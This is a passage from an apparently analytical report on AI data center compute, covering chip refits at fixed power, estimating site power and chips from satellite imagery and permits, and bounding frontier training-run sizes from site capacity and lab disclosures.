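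Meta's experience supports this. Ardestani and colleagues describe Dimmer, a system that checks the load every second and starts lowering chip power when equipment reaches about 97% of its limit. Dimmer added about 2% to the site's training speed. Dimmer, the choice of 960 watts and the later increase to 1,020 together gained Meta about 14%, much less than NVIDIA's figures for inference.

Racks can share power only if they are on the same supply. At Meta's site, some switchboards had plenty of spare power and others almost none, leaving 5–10% of the site's power stranded. Meta could move storage and other support racks to even out the load, but moving the GPU racks would have meant re-laying too much optical fiber.

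### Tokens per megawatt

NVIDIA's largest claimed efficiency gains are in tokens rather than FLOP. It claims that Blackwell Ultra, which followed GB200, produces up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H100's generation, and that Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as many as GB200. The data sheets imply that peak 8-bit speed per megawatt rises only 1.8-fold from H100 to GB200, then doubles with Vera Rubin.

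The other raw speeds cannot explain a tenfold gain either. From GB200 to Vera Rubin, 4-bit speed per megawatt doubles and memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can fetch data) rises 1.4-fold. The rest must come from faster connections between chips, better software and the choice of test. In NVIDIA's test, a model reads 32,000 tokens and writes 8,000 while responding quickly to each user. Older systems probably do especially badly on this test because they must run far below full capacity to keep replies fast.

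Training gains are closer to the change in peak speed. NVIDIA projects that Vera Rubin could train a very large mixture-of-experts model in a month with a quarter of the GPUs that GB200 would need. Each Rubin GPU needs about 1.7 times the power, so a site would get about 2.3 times as much training from each megawatt. Peak 8-bit speed per megawatt is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a refit would speed up training, but it can greatly understate how many more users a site could serve.

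### What makes a refit hard

A data center has to deliver power and remove heat at each rack, and new racks pack both into much less space. Meta allowed 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kW and weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. That is 19 kg per GPU, only slightly more than the 16 kg for an H100 server in NVIDIA's specifications, but the weight rests on a much smaller area. The owner may need to strengthen the floor under a few racks even though most of the old hall is now empty.

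The wiring may also be too small. At Meta's site, the panels that supply the racks can deliver up to 197.5 kW each, so a 227 kW Vera Rubin rack would overload a panel even if the building had power to spare. The owner would need to connect the rack to more than one panel or install larger panels.

Air cannot carry away enough heat from such dense racks. GB200 systems cool the GPUs and main processors with liquid and the remaining parts with air, while Vera Rubin uses liquid for everything. An older building therefore needs pipes, pumps and outdoor coolers. Meta avoided most of this work by placing two cooling racks beside each rack of 36 GB200s. The cooling racks transfer the liquid's heat to the air in the hall. They use about 3% as much power as the servers but take up twice as much floor space.

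Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. GB200 racks distribute power internally at about 50 volts, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide, so a 120 kW rack carries 2,400 amps. Lee and colleagues expect racks to reach a megawatt or more. At 50 volts, a one-megawatt rack would need 20,000 amps and very thick metal conductors. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the industry's planned move to 800 volts, which would cut that current to 1,250 amps. A building designed for today's racks would need new power equipment to switch to 800 volts.

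Moving to Vera Rubin is easier from GB200 than from H100s, because GB200 and Vera Rubin both use liquid cooling and, according to Glenn K. Lockwood, the same basic rack. NVIDIA also offers a Rubin system for standard racks with ordinary power supplies. Its wiring is more familiar, but the reference design still draws about 225 kW per rack, so it isn't much easier for a building to support.

A site can make up the computation it loses during a refit within months. If the refit takes 150 days, the time Epoch AI allows for fitting out a new building, a site moving from H100s to Vera Rubin needs about two months after reopening, and one moving from GB200s needs almost five. Owners can also refit one hall at a time, although a training run that needs the whole site would still have to stop or shrink.

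The value of the old chips is a stronger reason to wait. The owner has already paid for them, so replacing them makes sense only if the new chips earn more after their own cost than the old ones would have earned on the same power:

r × (P − k) > P, or P / k > r / (r − 1)

Here r is how many times more computation the new chips do per megawatt, P is the price of a unit of computation, and k is the cost of the new chips per unit of computation. Electricity cancels out because both sets of chips use the same amount. Replacing H100s with Vera Rubin gives an r of 3.6, so P must exceed 1.4 times k. Replacing GB200s gives an r of only 2, so P must exceed twice k. Selling the old chips, or moving them to a site with spare power, lowers both thresholds.

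SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026, cited on NVIDIA's H100 page, favor replacing H100s with newer chips. They put the cost of a million tokens from one model at $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200, a Blackwell chip. However, the tests used different software, so the chips do not explain the entire difference.

SiliconANGLE's *Reframing Jensen's Law* (2025) warns that NVIDIA's yearly releases could make a new system outdated before it has paid for itself. It advises upgrading only when power will remain the constraint for another 12–24 months and, preferably, when customers have already bought the extra output.

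### How quickly a fleet catches up

An owner with many sites would normally refit them over several years. Suppose a fleet with 100 MW of IT power starts with only GB200s, new chips improve by 40% a year, and the owner refits one fifth of the power each year, oldest chips first. The following table shows capacity after each year's refit, ignoring downtime.

| Year | Newest chips (H100e per MW) | Fleet average (H100e per MW) | Fleet total (H100e) | Growth over previous year |
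|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,210 | 1,210 | 121,000 | – |
| 1 | 1,690 | 1,310 | 131,000 | 8% |
| 2 | 2,370 | 1,540 | 154,000 | 18% |
| 3 | 3,320 | 1,960 | 196,000 | 27% |
| 4 | 4,650 | 2,650 | 265,000 | 35% |
| 5 | 6,510 | 3,710 | 371,000 | 40% |

The site's power stays fixed, but its computing capacity roughly triples in five years. The gains start slowly because 80% of the fleet still has its original chips after the first refit. If each refit shuts down a fifth of the fleet for 150 days, the first year's downtime removes about as much computing capacity as that year's new chips add.

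From the fifth year on, the fleet improves as fast as new chips do but stays about 20 months behind them, averaging 57% of their efficiency. Replacing chips every two years would raise this to 86%, but the owner would have to buy chips two and a half times as often. *CEO-DC* (2025) cites a study that recommends a two-year cycle for the GPUs that run language models. Companies that are also opening new sites have newer fleets on average than this model suggests, even if they never refit their existing sites.

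### Google Omaha and the search for real refits

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a Nebraska site has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power and projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW in July 2028. Computation would rise 4.5-fold, with power rising 1.7-fold and compute per megawatt 2.7-fold, from 840 to 2,290 H100e. Part of the increase would therefore come from added power, although the site might appear to show the effect of replacing chips.

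The gains come from new buildings, however. Epoch AI assigns each one 79 MW and assumes the chips in earlier buildings stay in place:

| Building | Opening date | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 H100e | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 H100e | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 111,000 H100e | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 H100e | 3,850 |
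| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 H100e | 5,080 |

The site therefore supports the claim that developers use better chips to get more computation from each new megawatt, but it provides little evidence about what they do with existing megawatts. Even the evidence about new megawatts is partly an assumption, since Epoch AI has to estimate which chips Google installed. The last two buildings do not exist yet. To match the forecast, chips in the fifth building would need to do about 3.6 times as much computation per megawatt as those in the third, or about twice as much as Vera Rubin.

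Refitting the first four buildings with the fifth building's chips would raise the site's computing capacity to about 2 million H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's forecast, without more power.

Few real refits at constant power are publicly documented. Data Center Frontier reports two of NVIDIA's examples from Vinson's talk. In one, NVIDIA and the data center company Equinix installed Blackwell racks, new power equipment and outdoor coolers in an air-cooled space designed for about 5 kW. In the other, a single large group of Blackwell systems replaced 2.5 MW of air-cooled equipment in an older hall.

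Both show that an old building can hold new AI systems. Neither includes meter readings or computing capacity from before and after the refit, and NVIDIA has an interest in making refits sound easy. Vinson also said that data centers rented to other companies had 100 GW of space filled with ordinary processors five to seven years old. Converting some of that space would increase AI's share of electricity use without larger grid connections.

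Meta's site offers more detailed evidence, but of a different kind. Meta put liquid-cooled GB200s into a traditional air-cooled building and compared them with H100s under the same site power supply. It was choosing between two ways to fill the site, and Ardestani and colleagues do not describe removing an earlier generation of AI chips.

There may be few examples partly because the first large groups of H100s are only about three or four years old, and owners can keep renting out chips for six years. Companies also rarely announce which chips they remove. If power remains scarce, the H100 sites built in 2023 and 2024 should be among the first to show whether owners replace working AI chips to free up megawatts.

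## What a site's power and size reveal about its computing capacity

Owners may replace the chips at those sites without announcing it, so outsiders have to estimate computing capacity from what they can see from outside. They can estimate a site's power fairly well from its cooling equipment, substations and generators, but can infer much less reliably which chips it contains.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

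Cooling equipment is the most useful clue to a site's power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used them to predict how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst identifies the equipment in a satellite image, counts the units and calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

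The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove.

An image of Google's Omaha site shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Most estimates are less exact. The product specifications suggest that real capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. An image shows the fans but not how fast they can turn. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a chip count, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of it. However, Epoch AI had used some of those figures to adjust the model, so errors at new sites may be larger.

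80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 500 MW probably has between 360 and 700 MW.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI's model for evaporative cooling towers gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

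The type of cooling matters because evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air over pipes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 meters) across. If they all serve the first building, each fan cools about 2 MW of computers. Each of the slightly smaller fans at Omaha can remove 15 MW of heat.

Forecasts for Fairwater have also changed a lot. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI projected that four buildings would draw 3.3 GW by late 2027, and warned that its figures for this site were more speculative than most. It now expects only two buildings, with 737 MW of IT power, to be running by then. The forecast changed partly because Microsoft has since redesigned the rest of the campus.

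Some sites have no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

### Substations, generators and company statements

A substation limits how much power a site can take from the grid, and its size is visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had said one substation would supply 150 MW. Satellite images showed another of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW, and the utility's announcements confirmed a total of 300 MW. Epoch AI's cooling model had given a much less precise estimate of roughly 200–500 MW.

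Permits for backup generators list the number of units and the power of each. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, so their total power can serve as an estimate of the site's peak power. But operators of the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup, which makes the estimate too low.

Permits can also differ from what a company has built. In April 2025, a photograph from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI had permits for only 15. By October, after public complaints, a satellite image showed 12.

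Company statements vary in reliability. On April 21, 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the opening date also slipped from late 2025 to the end of 2026.

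Combining several kinds of evidence gives the best estimates. Epoch AI had six sources for the total facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene in Texas. They gave figures between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe, the campus's developer, had given the IT power as 103 MW per building. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that six buildings had 618 MW, which is also 103 MW each. The two companies work together on the site, so their figures may have the same origin. The 147 MW estimate also fits the substations' combined rating of 1,200 MW, since eight buildings would need 1,176 MW.

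A site's power and cooling equipment can be largely in place before all its computers are running. In January 2026, Abilene's 1 GW substation was nearly finished, but only two of the eight buildings were operating. The cooling equipment and generators at Fairwater's first building looked complete from above in September 2025, almost seven months before the building opened.

Analysts therefore look for signs of activity. Neatly parked cars suggest that staff have moved in, and water vapor above a cooling tower suggests that it is running. Colored "ghosts" around the fans in a satellite image mean the blades were turning. Thermal images could eventually provide better evidence of actual power use. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters apart, which may be enough to pick out a working substation or a group of chillers.

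### Why floor area is a poor guide

Buildings of the same size can have very different amounts of power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The buildings in two zones had rows of cooling towers on their roofs. Those in the third zone had far fewer towers, and one building had no visible cooling equipment, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the third zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

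Denser racks also reduce the floor space that each megawatt needs. An ordinary data center needs about 100 racks to use 1 MW. The same power would supply about 56 of Meta's H100 racks, about eight GB200 racks, or four or five Vera Rubin racks. The cooling and electrical equipment does not shrink as much, because a megawatt of computers produces the same heat at any density. As racks get denser, a site's buildings therefore become smaller relative to the equipment around them.

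Epoch AI's measurements of two sites show how misleading area can be. The power figure for Colossus covers only its grid supply.

| Site | Total power | Main buildings | Whole site | MW per hectare of building | MW per hectare of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 300 MW | 7.3 ha | 39 ha | 41 | 7.7 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,176 MW | 36 ha | 350 ha | 33 | 3.4 |

Estimating Abilene's power from Colossus's power per hectare of the whole site gives about 2,700 MW, more than twice the real figure. Using building area instead reduces the error to about 26%. Colossus has older chips than Abilene but draws more power per hectare of building, so the age of the chips does not fully determine how much space a site needs.

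Photos taken before the roof goes on can help a little. The layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install, but the power of each rack remains unknown.

### From megawatts to chips

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from the images how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. Analysts have since become fairly good at estimating a site's power capacity, but they still cannot see the chips.

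When nobody has disclosed a site's chips, Epoch AI infers them from the owner and the opening date. It estimates which chips each company bought in each quarter and assumes they begin operating one quarter later. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes NVIDIA's B200. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips.

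The purchase estimates are uncertain. NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Even an accurate estimate for a whole company may be wrong for one of its sites if the company sends its newest chips to one campus and older ones to another.

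The type of chip makes a large difference. The following table uses Epoch AI's estimates for five sites from the second half of 2026.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | NVIDIA B200 | 369 MW | 446,000 H100e | 1,210 |
| Colossus 2 | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
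| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |

The three sites with NVIDIA chips are within about 5% of one another. An observer who assumed that every site used NVIDIA chips would overestimate New Carlisle's computing capacity by about half and Horinger's by a factor of 2.5.

### How the conversion factor goes out of date

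Because chips keep becoming more efficient, an observer who keeps using an old conversion factor will underestimate new equipment by a growing amount:

True capacity / estimated capacity = (1 + yearly improvement)^(age of the factor in years)

| Age of the factor | At 20% a year | At 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 5.4 |

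The biggest sites have achieved rates roughly between these two. At 40% a year, a two-year-old conversion factor already causes a larger error than a typical mistake about power. After five years, an observer still using the factor for H100 servers would credit a new 100 MW hall with 69,000 H100e when it actually had about 370,000.

The 40% figure is a long-run average from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). It is based on computing speed with 16-bit numbers, whereas H100e is based on speed with 8-bit numbers. The gain from a single generation can differ greatly from this average, as it did from GB200 to Vera Rubin in both formats.

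Applying a current factor to old chips causes the opposite error. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, applying the 2026 factor to chips from 2021 overestimates their computing capacity 5.4-fold. The right factor is the one for the year the owner installed the chips, so a campus built in phases needs several. Epoch AI's forecast for Fairwater in 2028 implies about 1,210 H100e per megawatt in the first two buildings and 2,380 in the nine later ones.

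A building's opening date is a good guide to the age of its chips until the owner replaces them. Replacing H100s with Vera Rubin systems gives a 3.6-fold gain in computing capacity but could leave the roof, the substation and the total heat output unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images are better for tracking construction than for tracking activity at a finished site, where few large changes occur.

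A refit might still leave some traces, such as new coolers outside an older building. Fans over part of a building might stop for months while workers replace the racks. An observer would need frequent, sharp images to notice the stopped fans, and each image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. An observer who missed the refit would underestimate the site's computing capacity by a factor of 3.6, even with a perfect estimate of its power.

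### Why these estimates cannot test whether sites absorb efficiency gains

Many other estimates have the same circularity as the figures for record sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects the computing capacity of OpenAI's planned US sites from their power and the trend in chip efficiency, except for Abilene, where Crusoe had disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building. Estimates made this way would show compute per megawatt rising every year even if it did not rise at real sites.

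Suppose the owner of a 100 MW site installs chips that are twice as efficient and uses them to do the same work with 50 MW, instead of doing more work with the full 100 MW as expected of a power-limited site. The chillers and substation would still be sized for 100 MW. An analyst who estimated the site's power from that equipment and knew about the new chips would wrongly conclude that its computing capacity had doubled and that it had absorbed the whole efficiency gain.

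Some of Epoch AI's figures for chip ownership, such as those for xAI, come from its own analysis of data centers. It avoids one form of circularity by not using these figures to infer which chips a site contains. But whatever data it uses, it must still assume that a site with a given amount of power is full of typical chips.

Only separate figures for chips and power can test that assumption. SpaceX, which owns xAI, provided both in its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the S-1 lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the site's first group of chips. Those chips amount to 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers and adds 14% for other equipment, which gives 1,160 H100e per megawatt of IT power. If SpaceX meant all IT power, the ratio is 1,320.

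The usual figure of 1,210 for GB200 systems lies between the two, so the conversion factor is accurate to within about 10% at this site. SpaceX's numbers also implied 946 MW of IT power by June 2026, close to analysts' estimates of about 850 MW from the visible cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the gas turbines.

This is good evidence that a new site whose chip type is known holds as many chips as its power suggests. It does not show what an owner does when better chips come out, because SpaceX gave figures for each group of chips only once.

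### Horinger and the effect of scarce chips

An estimate of computing capacity based on power can be far too high where chips are scarce and less efficient, as at Horinger. Four of its buildings look complete and have dense cooling, which Cottier and Bye estimate could support 286 MW of IT power. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, that would be about 336,000 H100e, but they estimate 81,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

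Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has the details that explain the difference. Only about 76% of rack space in the area around the campus was reportedly in use, so Epoch AI counts 216 MW for the four buildings. One building was not yet running in November 2026, which leaves 170 MW for the other three. The rest of the difference comes from the chips.

| Assumption | IT power | H100e per MW | Computing capacity |
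|---|---|---|---|
| All cooling in use, NVIDIA chips | 286 MW | 1,175 | 336,000 H100e |
| 76% of racks filled | 216 MW | 1,175 | 254,000 H100e |
| Three buildings running | 170 MW | 1,175 | 200,000 H100e |
| Huawei chips | 170 MW | 476 | 81,000 H100e |

Horinger has about 113,000 Huawei chips by this estimate, or one for every 1,500 watts of IT power. Colossus 2 has one NVIDIA chip for every 2,150 watts. Each Huawei chip therefore needs about 70% as much power as an NVIDIA chip, but it has less than 30% of the speed. The power comparison is partly circular, because the estimate of Horinger's chip count is based on the site's power, as well as its opening dates and Huawei's sales.

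Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger, or about 18 times if it has the 1.475 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI gives in another estimate. It has 5.6 times as much power and, using the lower capacity estimate, does 2.5 times as much computation per megawatt, so most of the gap comes from power rather than chip efficiency.

China has abundant energy, but more electricity would be of little use to Huawei without more chips. Horinger already had about 11% of all the Ascend 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. All 907,000 of those chips together would equal about 690,000 H100e, less than Colossus 2 alone. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, of which NVIDIA has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The empty rack space at Horinger is consistent with a chip shortage, but it could also mean that there were too few customers.

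Where power is plentiful, a company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each has a third of the performance of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, but the system has five times as many chips as an NVIDIA GB200 rack, so it is faster with 16-bit numbers. It also uses more electricity for the same work, so a megawatt at a Chinese site provides less computation than at an American one.

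In China, computing capacity per megawatt may even fall over time. Horinger's next building, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028, would add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100e. It would provide about 270 H100e per megawatt, well below the present 480, even though it would use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. The H100e measure ignores memory and networking, so the new chips could be more useful than this figure suggests. But an observer who assumed an improvement of 40% a year would overestimate the building's H100e capacity about threefold.

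DeepSeek is planning a 1 GW data center in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* points out that existing stocks of chips could not fill the site. With a peak PUE of 1.4 and the same power per chip as at Horinger, the site would need about 475,000 chips, equal to more than half of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. If DeepSeek finishes the cooling and substations before the chips arrive, satellite images will make the site's computing capacity look much larger than it is.

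## What computing capacity reveals about the size of a training run

The number and speed of a site's chips limit how much computation it can do in a given time, and therefore how large a training run it can complete. An outsider who knew both exactly could calculate that limit but not the size of any actual run, which may be only 1 or 2% of it.

### The upper bound

A run is as large as a site allows when it has every chip to itself. The formula for training computation then becomes:

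Largest run = H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × utilization × time

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had the computing capacity of 690,000 H100 GPUs (690,000 H100e). At 40% utilization, a 90-day training run on the whole site could use up to 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP. By November the site had about 818,000 H100e, which raises that limit to 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP. At the November capacity, a run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of recent frontier runs, would need the whole site for 43 hours.

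| Site | Computing capacity | Largest run in 90 days | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 H100e | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 18 days |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 H100e | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 5.2 days |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 H100e | 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.8 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 H100e | 9.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.0 day |

By the same formula, a site would need about 16,000 H100e, or 13 MW of IT power with GB200 chips, to complete such a run in 90 days. Even Horinger has five times that capacity.

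These limits depend on the assumed utilization and duration. At 100% utilization, New Carlisle could do 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, though real training runs fall well short of full utilization. The limit rises in proportion to the length of the run, but training one model for a year ties up the chips and produces a model based on year-old methods.

A site's capacity can also grow during a training run. New Carlisle went from 470,000 to 690,000 H100e in the 90 days to March 23, 2026. If the new chips arrived at a steady rate and joined a run already in progress, the limit on the run's size would be about 23% higher than one calculated from the December capacity.

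### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies rarely say how much computation their training runs take, but Anthropic did so on December 4, 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that public estimates have typically been too high. New Carlisle alone could complete about 50 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

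Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for pacing AI development. Under it, companies would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the main stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. An outsider who assumes that a much better model needed a much larger training run will therefore overestimate the run's size. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

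Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure on social media. He considers computing power a poorer guide to the pace of frontier AI than outsiders expect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that he also said the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks.

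Anthropic benefits from looking efficient as it prepares to sell shares to the public. But McCandlish supports rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and acknowledges that the disclosure gives competitors useful information. Both points make it less likely that the figure is deliberately low.

The statement covers most of Anthropic's released models, but not necessarily the largest, and it does not cover unreleased models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available Claude model.

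Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training computation, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models could have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP plausible for Fable 5.0 and expects a larger model in 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27. These figures are guesses, but even the 2027 figure is less than a third of New Carlisle's present 90-day limit.

Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models shows how an outsider can misjudge a training run. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers and the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed 16-bit numbers and about 25,000 H100s. Each change halves the estimate, so together they reduce it to about 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider could not detect either mistake from a site's power alone, because the same power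 is consistent with different number formats and different shares of the chips taking part.

### Where the rest of the computation goes

Several ordinary uses of a site, combined, can explain the gap between New Carlisle's limit and a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The values in this example are illustrative, not estimates of what Anthropic does there.

| Change in assumptions | Multiply by | Size of run |
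|---|---|---|
| Whole site for 90 days, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization | – | 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The run uses 16-bit numbers | 1/2 | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A third of the site serves users | 2/3 | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Other research takes three quarters of the rest | 1/4 | 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The run lasts 30 days | 1/3 | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Utilization is 30% | 3/4 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

None of these values is extreme, but together they reduce the size of the run about 48-fold. Many other combinations would give the same result, so an outsider who knew both the site's capacity and the size of the run still couldn't work out how the company divides its chips.

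Experiments take a large share of the computation. Researchers test many ideas at a small scale before they commit to a full run, and they also abandon some large runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. The final training runs of its released models accounted for a minority of the $5 billion.

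Newer figures from Anthropic show a similar division. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. These are shares of spending rather than of chips, and they cover the whole company, so a single site could be used entirely for training or entirely for serving users.

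Anthropic has also published estimates of how it uses its R&D computation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% in the week of July 13–20, and research carried out by AI about 12%. Neither figure separates final training runs from experiments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regularly publishing how computing power is divided and says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

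Rental prices offer a separate check on how small the final runs are. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million H100e-hours at 40% utilization. A B200, which counts as about 2.3 H100s, rented for $6.01 an hour in October, so the run would cost about $93 million, or twice that with 16-bit numbers. Anthropic's bill for six months was 48 to 96 times as much. Ten such runs would account for about 10–20% of it, and probably less, because a large customer can usually negotiate a lower price.

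Experiments may take even more computing power as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how labor and computing power together improve AI software:

Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI agents. Doubling computing power alone speeds up progress by 37%, while doubling both computing power and labor doubles the rate of progress. A company whose agents produce many more ideas therefore has good reason to buy more chips to test them, even if its final training runs stay the same size. Tadepalli says the argument does not depend on these exact exponents.

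Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, so the totals for those Claude models can't be missing a large amount of computation from it. But a month of reinforcement learning can involve far fewer operations than a month of pretraining on the same chips, because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts at tasks. This leaves chips waiting for data, just as serving users does.

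The size of a training run also depends on where the run is taken to begin. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes keep training existing models on more text instead of starting again. A developer could count only the latest stretch of training, or all training since the model's weights were randomly initialized. The second total could exceed the amount of computation the site could perform in the 90 days before the release.

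### Owners, tenants and their models

An outsider also needs to know whose models a site trains. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1's estimated capacity stayed the same, so someone monitoring its fans and substations would have had no reason to suspect that the user had changed.

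In this deal, SpaceXAI gave up the use of roughly half of the computing power at Colossus 1 and 2, which together had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100e, so Colossus 1 increased its total by more than a quarter. An estimate that credited Colossus 1 to its owner would have overstated SpaceXAI's computing power and understated Anthropic's.

Several tenants may also share one site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2; OpenAI and Microsoft as users of both Fairwater sites; and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as users of Lake Mariner in New York State. If the three companies at Colossus 2 shared it equally, each could complete a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, a third of the limit for the whole site. Their actual shares could be very different.

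Even a company that owns its chips may use many of them for work other than frontier models. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, uses slightly less than half of the total. Outsiders estimated that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its computing power for frontier AI and half for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. Meta has since put more emphasis on frontier AI.

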